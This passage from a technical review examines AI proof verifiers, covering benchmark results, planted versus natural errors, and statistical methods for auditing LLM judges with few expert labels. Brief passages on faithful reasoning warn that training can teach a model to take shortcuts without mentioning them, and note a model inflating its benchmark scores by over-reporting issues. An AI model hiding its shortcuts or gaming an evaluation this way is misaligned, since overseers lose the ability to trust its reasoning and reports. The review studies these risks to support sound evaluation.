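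In all of these cases, the verifier has to notice that something is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared omissions, contradictions and invented facts in chains of reasoning, and both people and models found omissions the hardest to detect. Unlike a contradiction, an omission gives the reader no specific phrase to object to. A model that can fill the gap may also do so without reporting it, which is the silent repair that Naik and colleagues observed.

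### Fatal and recoverable errors

AdvancedMathBench, which Kong and colleagues released in July 2026, is one of the most detailed tests of which proof errors models miss. In one part, models try to prove 245 university-level problems. In the other, they judge 888 model-written proofs that experts with doctoral-level training have annotated.

The experts read past the first error, because an early slip is often not what makes a proof fail. They distinguish two kinds of error:

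- A fatal error breaks the overall argument.
- A recoverable error needs only a small correction or a little more justification.

One proof in the benchmark is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter for its area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions for the direction of a normal vector, which is a recoverable error. Step 9 has a fatal error because it treats the only curve that satisfies the conditions for a minimum as the minimum, without showing that a minimum exists. A label that records only the first error would include the sign error and omit the fatal one.

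The size of an error doesn't determine whether it is fatal. For example, a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three papers.

A proof is scored as valid only if it has no errors of either kind. Solutions A and B would therefore both count as invalid, even though the gap in B can be filled in one line. The first two columns below show how often each model's verdict was right, averaged over four checks per proof.

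| Verifier | Pass rate on valid proofs | Catch rate | Balanced F1 | Score on invalid proofs when reasons count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 32.0 |

As on Hard2Verify, several verifiers scored poorly because they accepted most of what they were given to check. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of them, although it ranked second at writing proofs for the undergraduate problems.

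The last column is an average of partial credits, not a share of proofs. Another model compares the verifier's reasons with the experts' notes. Rejecting an invalid proof scores 1 if the verifier finds all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it finds the fatal one but misses some smaller ones, and 0.5 if its reasons are mostly wrong. Accepting an invalid proof scores 0.

Dividing this score by the catch rate gives the average credit per correct rejection, which is about 0.75 for GPT-5.5 and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude rejected proofs much less often, but the reasons it gave were usually right, perhaps because it mainly rejected the proofs with the clearest errors. The difference matters little if a pipeline only discards bad proofs, but it matters a lot if the pipeline repairs them or trains on the critiques.

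These rates don't apply to ordinary proofs, because the test set was filtered. The team had another model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate proof repeatedly and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. This removed proofs with obvious errors, so verifiers should do better on an unfiltered set. But it probably also removed flawed proofs that the model accepted every time, which are the most dangerous for a pipeline that relies on repeated checks.

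### What GPT-5.5 accepted

Kong and colleagues sorted the invalid proofs that two of the verifiers accepted by the kind of error missed.

| Missed error | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 | 100 |
| Wrong calculation | 15 | 32 |
| Incomplete argument, such as a missing case | 14 | 45 |
| Reference to the wrong earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
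| False mathematical statement | 5 | 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

Leaps account for almost half of GPT-5.5's misses, but they may be the most common error in the benchmark. The table doesn't include the number of leaps GPT-5.5 caught, so it can't show that leaps are harder to detect than other errors.

It also doesn't separate fatal errors from recoverable ones. The 11 references to the wrong step are mostly harmless because the mathematics is still right. The 11 misread problems are serious because those proofs establish the wrong result. Leaps could be either, since B2 skips a line of algebra, but another proof might skip the only difficult part of the theorem.

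GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often objected to routine steps that mathematicians leave out or to harmless choices of notation. So both of the model's main weaknesses involve judging whether a missing justification is routine. Asking it to be stricter would probably make it catch more unjustified leaps but also reject more valid proofs. A prompt that lists which results and conventions a proof may use without explanation addresses the problem more directly.

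### A verifier trained on expert labels

The team also trained its own verifier, starting from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and tested it on 94 annotated proofs held out from training. Each row except the last adds to the one above it.

| Verifier | Pass rate on valid proofs | Catch rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
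| More expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight checks that must all approve | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Grading the verifier's reasons as well as its verdict raised balanced F1 from 66.4 to 69.0. The extra expert labels made the verifier too strict, because most of them were for flawed proofs. The largest gain came from adding about 1,200 valid examples. The team made these by having models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then keeping the repairs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 approved. A developer who collects only failures may also end up with a verifier that is too strict, and can fix it by adding valid examples made this way.

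The eight-check rule accounts for only three of the 20.6 points gained. Even without it, the trained verifier beat GPT-5.5, but the sample was only 94 proofs. If about half of them were valid, each rate has a standard error of about five or six points. The verifier may also have seen the problems before, though not the proofs.

This verifier also grades the proof-writing half of AdvancedMathBench, where it has a reference solution. It accepted 64.5% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's proofs for the undergraduate problems and 48.9% for the problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.5 helped choose the repaired proofs that the verifier learned to accept, so the verifier could favour GPT-5.5's style of argument.

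The error rates from the 94 proofs can't be used to correct those scores. A verifier that accepted 15% of all flawed proofs would give a score of about 15% even to a prover that never wrote a correct proof, but this one gave gpt-oss-120b 2.2% on the doctoral problems. It evidently rejects far more than 85% of a weak model's flawed proofs. How many flawed proofs it accepts from a strong model matters more, and experts would have to grade a sample of that model's proofs to find out.

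### Errors that four newer models all missed

Stronger models have come out since these tests. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). Their balanced accuracy, the average of the pass rate and the catch rate, ranged from 80.7% to 85.4% on IMO-GradingBench and from 81.0% to 86.0% on whole solutions from Hard2Verify. Both benchmarks use contest problems, so the results don't show how these models would do on AdvancedMathBench's university-level proofs.

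The team also built its own benchmark. A Claude model wrote each proof in prose and in Lean at the same time, with one Lean step for each prose step, without seeing whether Lean accepted the steps. If Lean rejected a step and a second model attributed the rejection to the mathematics rather than to the formal syntax, the team labelled that step and all later ones wrong. The errors therefore arose naturally as the model tried to prove the theorem.

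The benchmark has 200 proofs, half of them flawed. Each of the four commercial models put at least one wrong label on the same 26 proofs. An example in the paper suggests that these 26 are not simply a list of shared blind spots.

The theorem states that, given 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, four of them have a product that is a perfect fourth power. There are nine primes below 26, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a square. According to step 5 of the proof, any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns.

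The argument in step 5 works, although the benchmark marks it as unjustified. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern, so we can set that pair aside and repeat. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step, and the other two models first objected at step 6.

The gap is in step 6, which counts pairs by the square roots of their products. Different pairs can have the same root, since 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 are both 36. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seem to have located the error correctly. The Lean version of step 5 already counts roots, which probably explains the label. The gap can also be fixed, because the four numbers in two separate pairs with the same root s already multiply to s⁴.

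The models did miss an important problem in another of the 26 proofs, which is unfinished. The proof has to find two different points at which a sum of quadratics is zero, but it stops after deriving an inequality and introducing a symbol in step 19. All four models accepted all 19 steps. None of the steps is false, so a form that collects only a verdict on each step has no natural place to report that the proof is unfinished. A separate question about whether the last step establishes the theorem would let the models report this.

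The labels are uncertain more generally. In an audit, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound in each of the two largest classes of mathematical error. The audit can't establish how many labels are wrong, because Claude Opus 5 is one of the four models under test. Experts would have to read the 26 proofs to separate the models' errors from the benchmark's.

### Planted errors and natural errors

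Planting errors in correct work is an easy way to test a verifier, because the tester knows where each error is. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to introduce various kinds of error into correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark contains 6,216 items. Five volunteers checked a tenth of them and found that over 92% of those alterations had been made correctly.

The best model at the time, a reasoning version of Gemini 2, scored 68.8 overall, and people scored 83.8. Missing conditions were again difficult. A 72-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen team scored 60.3 on them but 73.7 on plainly false statements.

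Such tests may overstate how well a verifier works in practice, for several reasons.

A planted error can contradict the text around it. If someone takes a correct solution to the minimum problem and changes x² + 4/x² + 5 to x² + 4/x² + 6, the rest of the solution still leads to 9, and that mismatch makes the error easier to find. In Solution A, by contrast, the final answer of 8 agrees with the faulty reasoning.

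The person or model planting errors may also choose ones that are easy to find. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors planted in 623 scientific papers, required each error to be detectable from the text alone. This makes the test fair but excludes errors such as misquoting a lemma from another paper in a proof.

In one small study, models also graded solutions less accurately when people had planted the errors than when a model had. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had people plant errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and had Claude Opus 4.6 do the same. They measured how closely other models' grades matched the intended ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement averaged 0.07 lower for the errors planted by people. On that set, no model reached 0.70 even with a reference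 solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Each set had only 48 solutions.

Direct comparisons of planted and natural errors come mostly from outside mathematical proof. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested models on factual errors made by swapping words and on 147 errors from published corrections. The models' performance differed substantially between the two sets, which the paper attributes partly to the background knowledge that real corrections require.

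The same problem can affect training. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained small models to recognise and correct planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku. The Gemma and Llama models performed more than 40 percentage points worse on their own errors than on planted ones. These are toy tasks, but the result suggests that training a proof verifier only on planted flaws is risky.

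Planted errors can also make verifiers look worse than they are. On PRMBench, the four commercial models tested by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues located the first error correctly in only 47% to 49% of items. One of the team's own verifiers, with 4 billion parameters, scored 48%, although it was well behind the commercial models on IMO-GradingBench. PRMBench's labels are probably part of the reason such different models scored about the same. About a quarter of its items contain redundant or circular steps, and a verifier that judges only correctness may rightly accept a redundant step.

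Planted errors are most useful for testing whether a verifier can detect a particular flaw at all. If it misses a case deleted from a short proof, it will probably miss one deleted from a long proof. But its catch rate on planted errors is a poor estimate of its catch rate on the errors solvers actually make.

### Errors in published papers

Nobody knows how many natural errors published papers contain, so *To Err Is Human* (2025) separately measured how often its AI checker's flags were correct and estimated how many errors it missed. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). For the second estimate, the team planted 90 mistakes, and the checker caught 60.0% of them overall and 66.7% of those in formulas. The 60% figure therefore has all the weaknesses of planted errors. The researchers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed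 mistakes substantive, so finding many real mistakes in a paper doesn't mean that its results are in doubt.

Corrections and retractions show where real errors occurred in papers. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 papers in mathematics and computer science that contained 29 errors in proofs or equations. It reports that a single model call would have caught more than half of the errors. The papers came from SPOT, a collection in which the authors or a retraction notice had confirmed every error. Because the errors were already public, a model's training data could have included descriptions of some of them.

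Eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the known errors in the collection of 100 research papers in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. These errors vary widely in importance. One author noted that a mistaken lemma affects the main result and added that "we do not know whether it is true". Another had fixed a lemma and left the main results unchanged. The benchmark gives equal credit for finding either error, so the missed 40% could be mainly fatal errors or mainly minor ones.

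A model also gets credit there for naming the right lemma, even if its objection is wrong. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which introduced SPOT, warns of the same problem and recommends that an expert review each flag.

Models can also raise their scores by reporting more problems. The test in *K2-Horizon* did not penalize false reports, and GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, compared with two to seven for the other models. A catch rate from such a test means little without the number of reports a reader would have to check.

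### What the written steps can't show

Even a perfect check of the written steps would not show whether those steps produced the answer. A model might arrive at 9 as soon as it reads the minimum problem, then write a correct derivation that did not affect its answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this influence by cutting the reasoning short. They keep the first k tokens, make the model answer, and record the probability p(k) that it gives to its final answer. If the full reasoning has T tokens, then

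causal importance = average over k of D(p(k), p(T))

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows with the difference between them. Suppose a model gives the answer 9 a probability of 0.9 after its full reasoning. If the probability was already 0.9 after the question alone and never changed, the causal importance is 0. If it stayed at 0.1 until the model had done the multiplication, the causal importance is high.

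A second measure, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning contains enough to reach the answer. The team deletes the answer from the reasoning and has GPT-4o-mini guess it twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two guesses match. This test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of reasoning task, rewarding only correct final answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. On one task, rearranging matrices, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

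Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Larger models on hard problems may therefore depend on their reasoning much more than this small model did on short puzzles. The problem also seems fixable. Training first on a small set of good reasoning examples raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without lowering accuracy.

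A proof's validity depends only on its text, so the text doesn't need to show how the model found the proof. But a developer who reads a model's reasoning to learn how it works, or to see whether it is cheating, needs the text to reflect what the model did.

Using the check as a training signal could let more errors get past it. If training penalises every shortcut that the reasoning mentions, a model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. For a step verifier, it is safer to reward the finished solution and neither reward nor penalise the working notes.

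### Will training and computation be enough?

There is good evidence that training improves verifiers. It raised the balanced F1 of Kong and colleagues' verifier from 61.5 to 79.1, and repeated checks raised it further, to 82.1. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from Lean, with no human annotation, which raised its balanced accuracy on IMO-GradingBench from 53.8% to 66.4%.

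Models that write better proofs also tend to be better at rejecting flawed ones. On 31 problems that appear in both halves of AdvancedMathBench, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.78 across 11 models. If that holds, models should catch more flawed proofs as they get better at mathematics.

However, the same progress changes the errors that verifiers have to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that errors by capable models remained hard to detect, even for verifiers that reason at length. Models that were better at writing proofs also tended to reject more valid proofs, so skill at writing proofs correlated only weakly (0.21) with overall skill at judging them.

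A higher score may also mean less in practice than it appears to. When the 4-billion-parameter verifier chose one of 16 proofs for each olympiad problem, 35.9% of its choices were correct, compared with 32.4% for random choices.

There is good evidence that more training and more checks catch more of a fixed set of errors, particularly those that a verifier already finds some of the time. The evidence is much weaker for errors that no run finds and for new errors made by stronger solvers. A rising score on an old benchmark doesn't show that the verifier is keeping up with the solver, because the solver's errors may be getting harder to find at the same time. A developer can measure this by having experts grade a fresh sample of accepted proofs whenever the solver changes and counting how many contain a fatal error.

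## Keeping a small set of human labels

Only experts can count the fatal errors in accepted proofs, and most projects can afford a few hundred expert labels at most. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) shows a common way to use few of them. In experiments on mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini labelled the training data for one language model, and master's students labelled the test set. On a sample of 1,000 items, the students agreed with GPT-4o mini 91% to 95% of the time, depending on the problem set. Even with agreement that high, most accepted solutions can be wrong if few of the solutions being checked were right.

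### When most solutions are wrong

Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hard problems, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted solutions, or 32%, are correct. If half of the 1,000 solutions had been correct, 90% of those accepted by the same verifier would be correct.

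When correct solutions are rare, the most effective improvement is to accept fewer wrong ones. Accepting 1% of wrong solutions instead of 10% would raise the share of accepted solutions that are correct from 32% to 83%, while accepting every correct solution would raise it only to 34%.

### Estimating the true share of correct work

A developer usually doesn't know what share of the solutions is correct, but can estimate it from the verifier's acceptance rate. Let t be the true share, s the acceptance rate on correct work, f the acceptance rate on wrong work, and q the acceptance rate on everything. Then

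q = s × t + f × (1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (q − f) / (s − f)

On AdvancedMathBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94% of valid proofs and 51% of invalid ones. If it accepts 60% of a new batch and these two rates still hold, the share of valid proofs in the batch is (0.60 − 0.51) / (0.94 − 0.51), or about 21%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

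*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw acceptance rate overstates the true share when t is below f / (f + 1 − s) and understates it above that point. For Gemini's rates, that point is 89%, so the raw rate would overstate the true share for almost any model.

The correction becomes unstable when s and f are close, because it divides by their difference. If Gemini's f were 0.55 instead of 0.51, the estimate would fall from 21% to 13%, and if f were 0.47, it would rise to 28%. When s and f differ by only 0.10, an error of one percentage point in q moves the estimate by ten points.

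The uncertainty depends on three sample sizes: n₁ correct solutions used to measure s, n₀ wrong ones used to measure f, and M verdicts used to measure q. Approximately,

variance of t = [q(1 − q)/M + t² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

With 50 correct solutions, 50 wrong ones and 1,000 verdicts, the standard error in the Gemini example is almost 14 points, so a 95% interval runs from zero to about 48%. More verdicts would hardly narrow it, since most of the uncertainty comes from f. Dividing the labels so that wrong solutions get about eight times as many as correct ones would reduce the standard error only to 11 points.

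### When a judge saves human labels

The same 100 labels could instead go to a random sample of the new batch. The fraction labeled correct estimates the true share directly, with a standard error of about four percentage points. In this example, that works much better than using the verifier.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues studied this choice in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026). They used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. Eight models answered each set, and each model judged the answers of the other seven, for 56 pairs of judge and answering model per benchmark. The study used answer keys in place of human labels, so it simulates human auditing without human mistakes.

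For each pair, the team calculated how many labels direct auditing needs for every label that calibrating the judge needs, at equal precision:

ratio = t(1 − t)(s − f)² / [t√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − t)√(f(1 − f))]²

The judge saves labels if this ratio is above 1, which was true of only six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and none on MMMU-Pro. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, with a ratio of 1.45, which means about 31% fewer labels. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, the ratio was 0.25, so calibration needed four times as many labels as direct auditing. Claude's verdicts in that pairing were 84% accurate, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been about 81% accurate, because GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly. For the Gemini example above, the ratio is 0.15.

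Even these ratios favour the judge, because they assume unlimited free verdicts and a supply of solutions already known to be correct or wrong. In practice, experts have to label solutions to find the wrong ones, and if they label a random sample, they have already measured the true share.

Choi and colleagues also calculated how much a human label must cost before using the judge saves money. The threshold was about 9 cents for the best pair and ranged from 34 cents to $21.55 for the other five. Expert labels for olympiad proofs cost more than most of these thresholds, so the judge is usually cheap enough to use on proofs, but it accepts too much wrong work.

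Other results also show that the savings are limited. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that a judge equally accurate on correct and wrong work must be right more than 85% of the time to save any labels, and that it helps most when about half the work is correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' responses, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier task. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. They found even smaller savings in their experiments.

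So a judge is most likely to reduce the number of human labels needed when it is a strong model checking a much weaker one. For a new frontier model, direct human labelling is the safer default.

A developer who labels a random sample can still get some benefit from the verdicts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a method called PPI++, which adjusts the result of direct labelling:

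estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (acceptance rate on everything − acceptance rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose experts find 22 of 100 sampled proofs correct, and the verifier accepts 63% of the sample but only 60% of the whole batch. The higher acceptance rate suggests that the sample has a larger share of correct proofs than the batch, so the 22% estimate should come down slightly. The best λ for Gemini's rates is about 0.3, which gives 0.22 + 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.63), or about 21%. The adjustment reduces the number of labels needed by only about 13% here, but λ shrinks towards zero as s and f get closer, so a poor verifier does little harm.

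### Which solutions to label

A random sample is the best way to estimate overall accuracy, but a pipeline builder also wants to know what is wrong with the solutions the pipeline accepts. Labelers can look for errors with little effort among solutions on which two verifiers disagree, but they also need a separate sample of the accepted solutions.

1. Run two verifiers and sort the solutions by verdict. If the pipeline sets some aside, as DeepSeek's did with proofs it couldn't label, make them a separate group.
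2. Draw solutions at random within each group, taking extra from the disagreements and from those that both verifiers accept.
3. Shuffle the sample and give it to experts without the verdicts.
4. To estimate a rate for the whole batch, weight each group's result by the size of the group.
5. Calculate the error rate among accepted solutions separately, with an interval.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 solutions and 300 labels:

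| Group | Solutions | Labelled | Found wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 4,000 | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Verifiers disagree | 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Both reject | 4,000 | 50 | 46 | 92% |

The weighted error rate is 0.4 × 6% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.4 × 92%, or about 51%. Dividing the 115 wrong solutions by the 300 labels would give 38%, which is too low because the sample overrepresents accepted solutions.

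Keeping only the solutions that both verifiers accept removes about 95% of the wrong ones. About 6% of the kept solutions, or about 240, are still wrong. The 95% interval is 3% to 11%, or roughly 130 to 440 solutions. The nine wrong solutions in the sample are also the most useful examples for improving the verifiers, because both verifiers accepted all nine.

Oversampling small groups makes the overall estimate less precise. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits with 200 labels. Taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, because most answers belonged to a few large groups. Sampling each group in proportion to its size cut the error to 2.5 points, slightly below the roughly 2.8 expected from a simple random sample. The stated confidence was often too high, but this didn't bias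 the results, since the team used it only to form groups.

### How many labels are enough

For a share p found in n labels, the Wilson interval is a good default:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

In the cybersecurity audit, experts reportedly found 46 of 50 verdicts correct. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 81% to 97%, so the error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 19%. A sample of 50 is enough to identify a poor verifier but too small to confirm an excellent one.

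To claim an error rate below 1%, experts need to check 299 randomly chosen items and find no errors. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain no errors only 5% of the time (0.99^299). If the experts find one error, they need a sample of 473 items. Hard2Verify's experts spent about two and a half hours per solution, so checking 299 similar solutions would take about 750 hours.

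*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) is a benchmark of how accurately models assess their own abilities. Models wrote its questions, and a question stayed in the benchmark if at least two of three models chose the same correct answer. An audit of 420 items reported a "genuine error rate" of 0.24%, or one item. If those items are treated as a simple random sample, the interval for the error rate is about 0.04% to 1.3%, so the audit doesn't quite establish a rate below 1%. The audit also found only 89.8% agreement, or about 43 disagreements, so the low error rate depends heavily on the decision not to count the other 42 as genuine errors.

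### Why experts shouldn't see the verdict first

Experts give stronger evidence when they label independently than when they confirm a model's label, even if confirming seems to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the difference in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who marked the themes in quotes from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by a model, and others worked without them.

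The researchers used majority votes of five workers as the correct labels and scored GPT-4 against them. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but its average F1 was 0.47 against the votes of workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against the votes of workers who had seen GPT-4's own suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time, although workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

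Agreement between reviewers doesn't remove the problem. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and on up to 38% with suggestions, because they had all seen the same suggestions. The task was subjective and the workers weren't specialists, so the effect on mathematicians may be smaller. But a proof checker's written argument is more persuasive than a label alone, which could make the effect larger.

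*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of labels confirmed in this way. A model classified 60 cases in which voting had chosen a wrong plan, and three people reviewed its labels without changing any. In the final labels, 57 of the 60 plans contained real errors, with a Wilson interval of 86% to 98%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for any influence the model's labels had on the reviewers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the annotation was not blind. A program that looks for harmless reorderings of steps identified the same three plans without real errors, which gives the result some independent support.

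Experts can still benefit from the verifier's objection if they record their own label before reading it and record any change separately. This second step is useful because some of GPT-5's objections to supposedly correct proofs turned out to be right. However, as in benchmark audits, rereading only the disagreements favours the model, so a second expert who sees neither opinion should settle some of these cases.

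### Measuring again when the generator changes

The values of s and f describe a verifier's performance on one generator's solutions. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of correct solutions changes, as long as s and f stay the same. A new generator can change both, since wrong answers from stronger models tend to pass fixed checks more often.

Fiedler shows that reused rates can mislead badly. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen (a gap of 0.38 between s and f) than for Gemma (a gap of 0.09).

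| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rates | −13 | −17 to −8 |
| Correction with shared rates | −33 | −49 to −19 |
| Correction with separate rates | 0 | −64 to +53 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +15 | +6 to +24 |

Using one set of rates for both models put the better model 33 points behind, which is worse than making no correction. Using separate rates for each model avoided a confident mistake, but the resulting interval was useless. Only PPI++ put the better model ahead, and it overstated the lead.

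Fiedler recommends measuring s − f for each model and comparing the two values before sharing any rates. This comparison can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. On the mathematics questions, the values were statistically compatible, but the shared correction still put two almost equally accurate models nine points apart.

Rates can also vary within one generator's output, for instance between easy and hard problems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that allows different rates for different parts of the data, but each part then needs its own labels.

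### When the experts are wrong

All these calculations assume the expert's labels are correct. If experts wrongly reject 2% of correct solutions, they will report about six errors in a set of 300 correct solutions. If they catch only 70% of real flaws, finding no errors in 299 items supports a claim that the error rate is below 1.4%, rather than below 1%. Choi and colleagues show that the correction formula also works for human labels, with the expert's acceptance rates as s and f. Measuring those rates requires solutions whose correctness is better established than the expert's labels, and such a set may not exist for hard proofs.

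Errors that experts share with the verifier are harder to deal with. If both overlook a missing case, the flawed proof counts as a correct proof that the verifier rightly accepted. This makes the measured catch rate too high, and more labels of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Choi and colleagues' method for removing expert error from a judge's measured rates assumes that the expert and the judge make mistakes independently. That assumption is doubtful for omissions, which are hard for both people and models to spot.

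Having two experts independently label part of the sample gives some idea of the problem. Disagreements should stay in the results even if a third expert can't settle them, because dropping them removes the hardest cases, as probably happened with ProcessBench. Suppose experts agree that nine of 150 accepted solutions are wrong and can't settle another 12. The error rate in the sample is then between 6% and 14%, depending on how many of the 12 are wrong. More labels would reduce the sampling error in both figures, but only a better way of settling disputed cases would narrow the gap between them.
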